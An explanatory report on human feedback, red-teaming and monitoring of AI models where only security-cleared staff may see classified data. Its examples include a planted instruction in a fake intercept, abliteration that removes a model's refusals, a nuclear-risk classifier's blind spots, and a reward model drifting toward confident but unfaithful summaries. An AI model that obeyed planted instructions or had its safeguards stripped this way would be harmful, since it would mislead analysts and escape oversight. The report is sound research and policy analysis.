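# Human feedback and oversight of AI when only security-cleared staff may see the data

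## What human feedback is, and what classification does to it

In AI development, human feedback means the judgements people supply while developers train and check a model. People write example answers, compare the model's answers, attack the model to find its weaknesses, and read its output once it is in use. For a commercial chatbot, a company can hire almost anyone with the right skills to do this work. When the data are classified, the law limits the work to people who hold a security clearance and have permission to see that particular material (the cleared pool).

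No known public study has measured whether oversight gets worse when only cleared staff may see the data. The relevant evidence is indirect and mostly American. The question is still practical, because the Pentagon approved AI from eight companies in May 2026 for networks that handle secret data and for a higher tier, according to the trade outlet Breaking Defense (2026).

### The ordinary pipeline

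An intelligence agency that intercepts more foreign-language calls and texts than its analysts can read might use a model to summarise each batch in a few lines of English. In one intercept, a man tells a colleague that the shipment might go on Thursday if the permit comes through. Summary A is "The shipment leaves on Thursday." Summary B is "Shipment possible Thursday; depends on permit." A reader without a clearance who saw only the two summaries would probably pick A because it is smoother. Only someone who can read the intercept would notice that A presents a possible shipment as definite.

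Training of this kind begins with example answers. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used a screening test to select 40 contractors, who wrote the answers they would want from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on a smaller, specialised body of data) using about 13,000 prompts with such answers. For the intercepts, an example answer is a summary that someone wrote while consulting the original.

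Next comes preference labelling, which means asking people which of two or more answers is better. The contractors compared answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team used their choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers raters would prefer. It gives every answer a score, r, and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = s(r(A) − r(B)), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

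Here s is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both scores does not change the prediction. During training, the penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. With a gap of 1 in A's favour, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. Statisticians call the formula the Bradley–Terry model, and Lambert (2026) opens his treatment of reward models with it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

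The formula doesn't include whether a summary is true. Suppose, for illustration, that 88 of 100 uncleared readers prefer the smooth summary A. The reward model then scores A about 2 points higher than B. If only 27 of 100 readers who have seen the intercept prefer A, the model scores A about 1 point lower than B.

In the last training step, the model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards answers that score highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 prompts without any new human labels. A summariser trained on the uncleared readers' choices would drift towards summaries that confidently give the day as Thursday, with no person in the loop to object. Developers can also repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers and training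 a new reward model, so they may need their raters more than once.

Raters preferred the largest trained model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. The result more relevant to the intercepts comes from summaries and other tasks where the answer should contain only information from the source. The trained models made things up in 21 percent of these cases, against 41 percent for GPT-3. Somebody had to compare each answer with its source to get that count, and an uncleared reader cannot do that.

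Developers have since added other methods. Lambert treats RLHF as one part of "post-training", alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This last, newer technique is for tasks whose answers developers can check automatically, such as mathematics and code. A half-audible phone call has no reference answer to check a summary against, so people, or models that stand in for them, still have to judge intercept summaries.

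Before release, developers red-team the model, deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer might plant a sentence in a fake intercept telling the model to leave a certain name out of its summary, or feed it slang that it will take literally. After release, people or software do output review, checking what users ask the model and what it answers.

### Levels, compartments and closed networks

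American classification rests on a presidential order, *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009). It set three levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The order still defined those levels in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system from within the National Archives.

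Officials may classify intelligence sources and methods, which covers the intercepts. The summaries are normally classified too, because under Obama's order anyone who summarises classified information must carry the source's markings over to the new document. An uncleared reader who could judge a summary's clarity may therefore lawfully see only a version with the secrets removed, or an imitation. The order also lets officials classify a compilation of individually harmless items if together they reveal something new. A long list of the summariser's mistakes might well qualify, since it could show which dialects or code words the agency reads badly.

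A clearance does not give access to every file at its level. Agencies divide the most sensitive material, which usually includes intercepts, into compartments open only to people admitted by name. A person must also need the information for their task, a rule called need-to-know. The federal rules for contractors, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), require an authorised person to have a favourable eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know.

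Under federal regulations (eCFR), a contractor and its employees may not have access to classified information until the government has found the company eligible, a status called a facility clearance. A data-labelling firm without one cannot start classified work, even if its staff hold clearances from earlier jobs. Officials decide separately whether the company can store classified material safely. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees access and storage for an estimated 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

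Classification also limits which computer systems can be used. ISOO (2026) told agencies in March that their staff may not enter classified information into any AI system that connects to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment not accredited for such information. Much of this work runs on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet or to less secure networks. Neither crowd-work websites nor developers working from their own offices can reach them. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that models on classified systems could be used on classified data but not trained on it. The Pentagon was then planning secure sites where companies could train models on the data and where only company staff with clearances would have access.

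### How many people, and how long it takes to add one

The totals look generous. About 5.4 million people were eligible for classified access or for a sensitive position in October 2022, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), and about 5 million of them belonged to the Defense Department or its contractors. Eligible people do not all see secrets, however. The last full breakdown is older and comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, in ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020):

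| Position on 1 October 2019 | People |
|---|---|
| Eligible for a clearance at any level | 4,243,937 |
| Eligible and "in access", meaning briefed in | 2,949,756 |
| In access at Top Secret | 1,251,958 |
| Contractors in access at Top Secret | 472,576 |

Newer counts are rougher. The defence population has grown steadily, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of clearance reform. But that count includes people who have left their posts and still hold eligibility, and it omits four intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications.

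None of these figures describes the cleared pool for the intercepts. A rater there needs Top Secret eligibility, a current briefing, admission to the compartment, a task that requires these messages, a desk in the right building and a command of the language. Agencies do not publish headcounts for single compartments, so any number is a guess. If 400 people may open the compartment, 50 of them read the language and one in eight of those can leave other duties, about six remain. At five minutes a prompt, the 33,000 comparison prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used would take 2,750 hours. That is 69 hours each for forty contractors, but more than eleven working weeks each for six analysts. A narrow summariser may need far fewer labels, though the analysts also have their own jobs to do.

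An agency also cannot enlarge the pool quickly. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives the latest official government-wide averages, measured from the start of a case to the final decision for the fastest 90 percent of cases. From January to March 2026, cases for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret, averaged 148 days, and those for moderate-risk positions, which include Secret, averaged 85. The council projected 146 and 82 days for the following quarter, against targets of 75 and 40. The high-risk average had been 220 days two quarters earlier, but this improvement may not last, because DCSA's stock of open investigations rose in the spring, to 121,000 according to one of the council's documents and more than 152,000 according to the other.

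Contractors, including the staff of AI companies, wait longer. DCSA's averages over all contractor cases, which the trade site ClearanceJobs published later in 2026, were 197 days for an initial Secret clearance and 243 for Top Secret, made up of 20 days to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. These averages differ from the council's numbers partly because the council's leave out the slowest tenth of cases. Government-wide data also include a very large number of military recruits, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026). The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* gives an average of nine to twelve months for the intelligence agencies, some of which require a polygraph test, and says that an existing clearance may not shorten the wait.

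The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of people in vetting can start work after a preliminary decision, but starting a job does not by itself give anyone access to a compartment. All these times may also be unreliable. GAO found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analysed for 2024 were inaccurate, and that much of what officials had reported for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. Officials told GAO that they had corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 on.

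### Where each restriction touches the pipeline

For the intercept summariser, the restrictions fall on different steps:

| Step | What people must see | What limits them most |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | The intercept | Compartment and language |
| Preference labelling | The intercept and the rival summaries | Need-to-know, and analysts' time |
| Reward model and RLHF | Training data and failed runs | Air-gapped network, facility clearance |
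| Red-teaming | The working model, and how real targets talk | Months of vetting for outside specialists |
| Output review | Users' questions and the model's answers | Need-to-know across compartments |

The need-to-know rule complicates two of these steps, labelling and output review. An analyst who may read the intercepts to track smugglers may not use them to grade a model until someone decides that labelling requires reading them. If analysts from several compartments use the same model, a person who reviews all of its answers needs wider access than any of its users, and the rule is meant to limit how many people have such wide access.

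### Four measures of oversight quality

Whether oversight gets worse depends on how we measure it. The easiest measure is inter-rater reliability, which is how closely independent raters agree about the same items. Researchers often report it as an intraclass correlation from 0 to 1. They can calculate it without knowing the right answers, which makes it attractive in secret work but means it can't show whether the raters are right.

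Accuracy is how well a judgement matches the facts, such as whether the man on the phone did commit to Thursday. Six analysts who learned the same wrong meaning for a code word will agree with each other and all be wrong. Their mistake is a shared bias, an error that all members of a pool tend to make in the same direction, and averaging their answers does not remove it.

Coverage of failures is the share of the model's possible faults that anyone looks for and finds. A team might grade every summary correctly but never test the model on a dialect that no one on the team speaks.

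Overseers are independent if they do not answer to the people who built the model or depend on it, and if they can report a fault without losing their access. In a small compartment, the official who runs the summarising programme may also have a say in who is admitted, and therefore in who can check the programme.

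## Labelling and fine-tuning inside classified facilities

Cleared people already label data on a large scale, though almost all the public information is about labelling images. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the military and intelligence services, has a labelling contract called Sequoia that its officials describe as the government's largest. NGA (2024) requested bids for the contract, worth up to $708 million over up to seven years. In September 2025 it chose Enabled Intelligence, a start-up in Falls Church, Virginia, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements*.

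### The Sequoia contract

Sequoia mainly serves Maven, a programme that uses computer vision to find and track objects in imagery. A labeller marks and identifies each jet in an aerial photograph, and a model trained on many such photographs learns to find jets by itself. Hannah Wyman of the St. Louis Post-Dispatch gives counting jets as an example of the work the company's staff do. NGA also wanted labels for language processing and for automating office work. It posted the full request on a classified website, so outsiders cannot read the standards the labels must meet.

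The Defense Department ran Maven until NGA took it over in 2022, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract*. In July 2024 NGA gave Scale AI, a large commercial labelling company, a one-year "bridge" contract worth $24 million to label for Maven. Sequoia's $708 million ceiling averages about $101 million a year over seven years, roughly four times as much. But a ceiling only limits what the agency may order. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* reports that the seven years consist of a three-year base period and a four-year option.

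Enabled Intelligence is small for a contract of that size. It had more than 130 employees when it beat Scale AI to the award, according to Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI*, and 60 percent of them were neurodivergent, a term that covers conditions such as autism and ADHD. If NGA spent up to the contract's ceiling, that would be about $780,000 a year for each of 130 employees. Either the company will grow substantially, or much of the money will go to partners such as the defence contractor BAE Systems, or NGA will never order that much. Melwood, an organisation that finds work for people with disabilities, expected the contract to create up to 100 jobs for them in Northern Virginia (Melwood, 2025). Melwood and Enabled Intelligence had already set up a labelling bootcamp as part of a plan to recruit and train 100 annotators (Melwood, 2024).

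The entry requirements for annotators are mostly about security. Enabled Intelligence's job advert *Geospatial AI Data Annotator* lists US citizenship, eligibility for a Top Secret clearance with access to compartments, and weekday attendance at the Falls Church office as requirements. Experience of labelling images is only "nice to have". The advert mentions both classified and unclassified data, so a recruit could presumably label unclassified images while waiting for a clearance. On its web page *Enabled's expert team and innovative AI tools*, the company says it has its own secure rooms and uses no foreign contractors.

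Peter Kant, the company's chief executive, told Wyman that neurodivergent workers outperform others at this work because they are good at recognising patterns. Melwood's *Redefining Talent Strategy in the AI Economy* (2026) makes a similar claim about speed, accuracy and staff turnover. The claim may well be true of counting jets, but both organisations have an interest in making it, and no public error rates are known to check it against. Nor can anyone compare these labellers with the wider cleared workforce on this point. MITRE's *Enabling Neurodiverse Talent in the Intelligence Community* (2025) quotes a finding by the research organisation RAND that the number of neurodivergent people who work in US national security is unknown.

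Little is public about quality checks either. Enabled Intelligence recruits quality-control analysts, according to its *Join us* page, but there are no known public figures for how many labels they recheck or how often labellers disagree. In GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, NGA's director when it issued the request, described a separate pilot scheme that holds finished imagery models to common standards of accuracy and location error. He expected adversaries to tamper with training data, and he trusted "the 10, 20, 30, 40-year veteran" to notice. So although newcomers can mark the objects, NGA relies on people with decades of experience to see when a model has gone wrong. Such people are much harder to find, and judging an intercept summary takes experience closer to theirs than to a bootcamp graduate's.

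### Why marking objects differs from comparing answers

If two labellers draw boxes around the same jet in an image, a supervisor can check their labels by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. Two 10-by-10 boxes offset sideways by two units share 80 square units and cover 120, which gives a score of 0.67. A sharper photograph may later show whether the object was a jet.

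When analysts choose between two summaries of a half-audible phone call, their choices are hard to check. Two analysts may both understand the call and still choose differently, because one prefers a summary that includes a caveat about a permit and the other prefers one that is quicker to read. A supervisor cannot tell from their choices alone whether one of them misheard.

Public evidence that cleared staff do this kind of preference labelling for language models is scarce. Enabled Intelligence advertises fine-tuning and evaluation of language models, and Sequoia's scope includes language, but neither shows that anyone has compared a model's answers. No known public document states how many cleared raters do this work or how many comparisons they have made. Such raters may still exist, since an agency could easily classify the programme. Sequoia's example applies to language models mainly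 in its logistics: who may be hired, where they must work and how long they wait.

### Fine-tuning on an air-gapped network

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review disclosed the Pentagon's plan for training AI models on classified data. According to its report, a copy of a company's model goes into a data centre accredited for classified work, where technicians pair it with the data. For the intercept summariser, the process would run roughly as follows.

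First, the developer exports the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A small model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Security staff scan the files, then carry them to the classified network on approved media or send them over a one-way link. The developer has to trust the site too, because anyone who copies the weights has the product.

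Analysts inside the compartment then prepare the training data by writing example summaries or comparing the model's attempts. Their work carries the same classification markings as the intercepts.

Next comes the training. Call the original weights W and the classified data D. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the model's errors on D, and ends at

W′ = W + Δ(D)

where Δ(D) is the total change. Some teams leave W alone and store the change in a small add-on called an adapter. In both cases the software calculates Δ from the intercepts themselves. If the run fails at two in the morning, the developer's engineers cannot look at the logs from home, because the logs may quote intercepts.

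The team tests the new model on intercepts it kept out of the training data. If the model passes, the team deploys it on the same network, and it stays there.

Δ has to stay inside the facility because it may contain secrets. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) points out that models sometimes repeat their training text word for word and can also reveal its substance in paraphrase. The paper concerns companies' confidential files, but the mechanism is the same. If the developer added Δ to its public model, anyone with an account could try to extract the intercepts. Officials therefore have good reason to treat the tuned weights as no less secret than the data. This also prevents the developer's uncleared safety researchers from examining the tuned model, adding to the limits on what a vendor can see once its model is in use.

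The facility can still adopt the developer's improved models, but each upgrade takes work. Changes calculated for the old model's weights will generally not fit the new ones, so the team must bring in the new model, train it and test it again. It can reuse the example summaries, but the comparisons become outdated faster because they are between answers that the old model wrote. With two upgrades a year, each of the six analysts in the earlier illustration would spend about 23 working weeks on comparisons.

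Changing suppliers raises the same problem. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that about 90 percent of the military's classified work had moved off models from the AI company Anthropic. The move followed a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Any classified tuning of Anthropic's model would not have carried over to its replacements. The speed of the switch may mean that little of the work depended on such tuning, which would fit The Decoder's report that companies could not yet train on classified data.

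### One model, several compartments

A model kept on a secret network can still leak information from one compartment to another. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a data company, says that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if an agency trains one assistant on everything. He gives the example of an Iraq analyst who has no need to read reports from secret sources on Chinese weapons, but who could ask the assistant for those sources' real names.

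Bhatt and colleagues argue that an agency filtering the answers could check only their text, and could not determine whether an answer came from data that the user may not read. The name of a port, for example, could come from a newspaper or from an intercept.

Differential privacy is a more formal defence. A training method is ε-differentially private if adding or removing any single record changes the probability of every possible result by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 0.1, the probability changes by at most about 11 percent, so the model reveals little about any one intercept. But a compartment holds many intercepts about the same people. For a group of k records, the maximum factor is e^(kε). For 100 related intercepts and the same ε, it is about 22,000, which is too large to give meaningful protection. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that protecting whole groups of records this way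 would make the model too poor to use.

They propose a blunter rule: a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they are authorised to read every document in its fine-tuning data. The choice of training data then becomes a problem about a graph. People stand on one side and documents on the other, with a line wherever a person may read a document. A safe model corresponds to a set of people and a set of documents with every possible line between them, which mathematicians call a biclique. One option is to pick the biclique with the most lines. Suppose 400 people may read compartment A and 300 may read compartment B, and 40 of them may read both:

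| Trained on | People who may use the model | Documents | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 400 | 10,000 | 4.0 million |
| B only | 300 | 20,000 | 6.0 million |
| A and B | 40 | 30,000 | 1.2 million |

The combined model covers the most documents, but by far the fewest people may lawfully use it. Finding the best biclique is computationally hard when there are thousands of overlapping access lists, so Bhatt and colleagues start from each existing list and check which other users it could include. They work at Microsoft, which sells a product built on this rule, but the argument for the rule does not depend on the product.

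Under this rule, the combined model's raters, red-teamers and reviewers would also have to come from those 40 people. The proportions that earlier left six raters out of 400 would leave fewer than one out of 40. Even this rule may be too loose for classified data, because a model trained on thousands of documents is arguably a compilation, and officials can classify a compilation in its own right.

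Another approach is to train a separate adapter for each set of permissions, which *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists among existing methods. *Permit* (2026) argues that fixed partitions scale poorly as roles and permission levels multiply. Ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations. Most would apply to no one, but each adapter in use would need its own labels and tests. Both papers suggest adjusting the model's internal signals while it answers, according to what the user is allowed to know. That would require fewer adapters, but the secrets would still be in a shared model, and a security officer might not accept a method that works only most of the time.

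The companies that German interviewed avoid the problem by not training models on secrets. They keep the documents in isolated libraries and use a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When an analyst asks a question, the system fetches passages that the analyst is allowed to use, and an ordinary commercial model on a secure server writes an answer from them. Many such systems then erase the exchange. The method suits the need-to-know rule well, and an agency can replace the model without losing anything.

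Bhatt and colleagues regard retrieval as a complement to fine-tuning, not a replacement. Retrieval could give the summariser a glossary of the smugglers' code words, but it would not reliably stop the summariser from changing "might go on Thursday" to "leaves on Thursday".

### What became of the March 2026 plan

Under the plan that MIT Technology Review disclosed, the Pentagon would measure how well models performed after training on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite imagery, before moving to classified data. No results of that test are known to be public, nor is any confirmation that a company has since begun training on classified data.

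The public record since March mostly covers deployment. The May 2026 agreements allowed eight companies' technology onto classified systems, but Senator Warren's office complained in July, in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), that the Pentagon had published "virtually no details" of the terms.

More details came out in September through a lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The original contracts, awarded to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025, were worth up to $200 million each. They allowed the companies to receive test datasets for military uses and briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon hoped for "iterative refinement" of the models in areas such as intelligence analysis. A February 2026 amendment provides for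 OpenAI engineers to work inside military commands.

These terms are consistent with a training programme, but they don't prove that one exists. "Refinement" could mean retraining the weights or just rewriting the model's instructions. A test dataset is different from training data, although a company that knows the test can develop its next model to do well on it. If the dataset is unclassified, this may be one of the few ways military needs can influence the model everyone else uses.

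The government blacked out the parts of the contracts that would help most: its descriptions of work added in later versions, and the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amendment. The released documents for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks.

### Military language models and the people behind them

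The Pentagon wants models that behave differently from the public ones. In a contract document released in the same lawsuit, it asked OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The military got its own ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing, but only for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

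*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested how often 31 public models and three military ones refused questions developed by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The highest refusal rate was 98.2 percent. Using veterans is a sensible way round the clearance problem, since they know what soldiers ask and can write unclassified questions about it.

The researchers then edited a military-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, using abliteration, a technique that finds and suppresses the pattern in a model's internal signals associated with refusing. The share of questions answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 percent in relative terms. The answer rate does not measure whether the edited model also answers questions it should refuse. Because abliteration needs no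 new preference labels, a small team on a closed network could remove a model's refusals without asking raters whether it should.

Preference training is rare in the published military models. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) compares three earlier models, MilChat, trained on data about military equipment; TRACLM, on doctrine; and EdgeRunner 20B, on data for particular defence tasks. All three were fine-tuned on example answers, but none had a preference stage. The Chinese work in the comparison had none either, including CMNEE, a dataset for extracting events from military news, and MLRIP, an earlier model of military language. No comparable figures for British models or labellers are known to be public.

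Park and colleagues did add a preference stage. Their work is the clearest example from an allied country, although it uses no classified data. The team came from two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, which funded nearly all of the work. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese open-weight model, on US military publications and on 255,000 questions and answers that other models had generated from doctrine and defence news.

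For the preference stage, they used about 19,000 of these answers as the preferred ones and had a model write a worse alternative to each that was fluent but incomplete, too general, poorly supported or subtly confused, so nobody compared the answers. An agency could run the same process on an air-gapped network with little work from its analysts, but the model being trained would learn to avoid only the kinds of mistake that someone had thought to request.

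Accuracy on the team's multiple-choice questions rose from 72 percent for the original model to 85 percent after fine-tuning and 86 percent after the preference stage. The preference stage also used 273,000 general preference pairs, so the military pairs may have contributed little to the final one-point gain. GPT-5, a much stronger general model with none of this training, scored 92 percent.

At the end, five practitioners from a defence company audited 400 of the test's 3,611 questions and passed all of them. A question could miss one criterion and still pass. Factual correctness was one of the criteria, so a question with a wrong answer could still have passed.

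## Red-teaming by cleared experts

The best documented case of cleared experts red-teaming a commercial AI model began in April 2024. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, started testing whether Anthropic's model Claude would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic could not easily judge this alone, because it is hard to tell a correct answer from a wrong one without knowing how the weapon works, and most people who know are not allowed to share that knowledge.

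### The NNSA and Claude

NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) in a top secret environment. The company did not disclose the findings, so outsiders don't know how often Claude gave a dangerous answer. No known public source gives the number of testers or the hours they spent.

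After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators that could leave the secure environment. These signs distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that the company's team could read. Similarly, analysts who had watched the intercept summariser fail could tell the developer, without sharing any calls, that it drops conditions such as "if the permit comes through".

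Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. The NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated these prompts, some harmful and some benign, from examples the NNSA provided. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran the classifier on the prompts, and NNSA staff checked whether its scores matched the right labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

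This required little time from the few experts available. They supplied examples and checked a few hundred labels, while uncleared engineers did nearly everything else.

### What the test results imply

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and labelled the other 5.2 percent benign. It flagged none of the benign prompts, and 96.2 percent of all its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first reported the errors the wrong way round and was later corrected.

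These percentages also reveal the make-up of the test. The only errors were missed harmful prompts, so if h is the share of prompts that were harmful,

0.052 × h = 0.038, which gives h ≈ 0.73

About 73 percent of the test prompts were harmful. In a set of 300, that means roughly 219 harmful prompts and 81 benign ones. The classifier missed 11 of the harmful prompts.

Zero false alarms on 81 benign prompts is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4 percent. If the classifier wrongly flags a fraction f of benign prompts, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 81 is (1 − f)^81, which is about 5 percent when f is 0.036.

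A rate like that would matter a great deal in use, because very few people who ask a chatbot about nuclear subjects are trying to build a weapon. If p is the share of conversations that are harmful and s is the share of those that the classifier catches, then the share of its flags that are correct is

s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose that 100 in every million nuclear conversations are harmful. The true number is not public, so this is only an illustration:

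| False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Benign conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 95 | 36,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

We can't tell from the test which row is closest to the truth. In the first row, a reviewer would read about 380 flagged conversations to find one that mattered, while in the last, half the flags would be right. Showing with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 benign prompts without a false alarm. The NNSA's experts wouldn't need to check most of these. A physics teacher can recognise a homework question about fission, which would leave the experts free for the borderline cases.

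The figures could also overstate how well the classifier works. Anthropic called the testing preliminary, and its account does not make clear whether the final scores came from new prompts or from prompts already used to adjust the classifier. Classifiers usually do better on prompts used to tune them.

### False alarms in real traffic

Anthropic next ran the classifier on a percentage of real Claude conversations. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, reviewed flagged conversations in groups and used the extra context to identify these as harmless. Anthropic has not said how many false alarms there were. It concluded that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that synthetic prompts don't capture well.

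In one informal test, Anthropic's red-teamers sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged them. This is encouraging, but a competent spy would try to make their prompts look like a student's.

Under this arrangement, Anthropic's reviewers can see users' conversations, but all they know about weapons comes from the shareable list. The NNSA staff who know which details of weapon design matter don't see the conversations. Either group could tell that a question about the news is harmless. But if a graduate student's question came close to a classified detail, Anthropic's reviewers might not realise, and NNSA staff might never see it.

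Gault's *Anthropic Has a Plan* (2025), a WIRED article, reports a more basic objection. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, argues that a language model is only as good as its training data. If Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, she says, the classifier is moot. She may be right about the secrets, but a model could also help a weapon builder by collecting and explaining public facts, and the classifier is meant to catch that too. A year of expert attacks should have shown the NNSA whether Claude could give real help of this kind, but the findings are secret, so Khlaaf's objection has had no public answer.

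### Classified testing by CAISI

The NNSA pilot covered one danger and one company's models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests more widely. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can find capabilities that the model's refusals would otherwise hide.

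Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the testing would take place in classified environments. NIST says more cautiously that the agreements "support" such testing, and it does not say how many of the 40 evaluations were classified.

CAISI can draw on a wider range of experts than any single agency because it chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The taskforce began in November 2024 with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, including ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and from the National Institutes of Health. Its subjects, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. More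 than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. This range should help testers find more kinds of failure, since a weapons physicist and a virologist will think of different attacks. It does less to make the testing independent, because all of the members work for the same government.

The public sees little of the results. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about press reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, and asked it to let CAISI publish them as far as possible. His letter cites two evaluations as examples of CAISI's work, both of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). According to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the officials who gave the instruction included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director and one of the letter's recipients.

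The halt was partial, as CAISI has published findings about foreign competitors' models since the reported instruction. In July, it and its British counterpart published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which includes results on how well that model, also Chinese, could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Most of what CAISI learned about unreleased models under its agreements with American companies is still not public.

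More of this testing is becoming secret by design. An executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers. The order also called for a voluntary framework for testing models before release, and the White House does not plan to publish that either, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy led to the release of 132 pages of records in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the framework had been revealed only "very partly".

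Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable. Gray Swan, a security start-up that tests AI models, also keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data, but it publishes every model's results and describes its methods in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Scores can be sensitive too, for instance if criminals could use them to find the public model that is best at breaking into hospitals. This is a much weaker reason for secrecy when only the developer can use the model, and it does not justify withholding the method or the size of the team.

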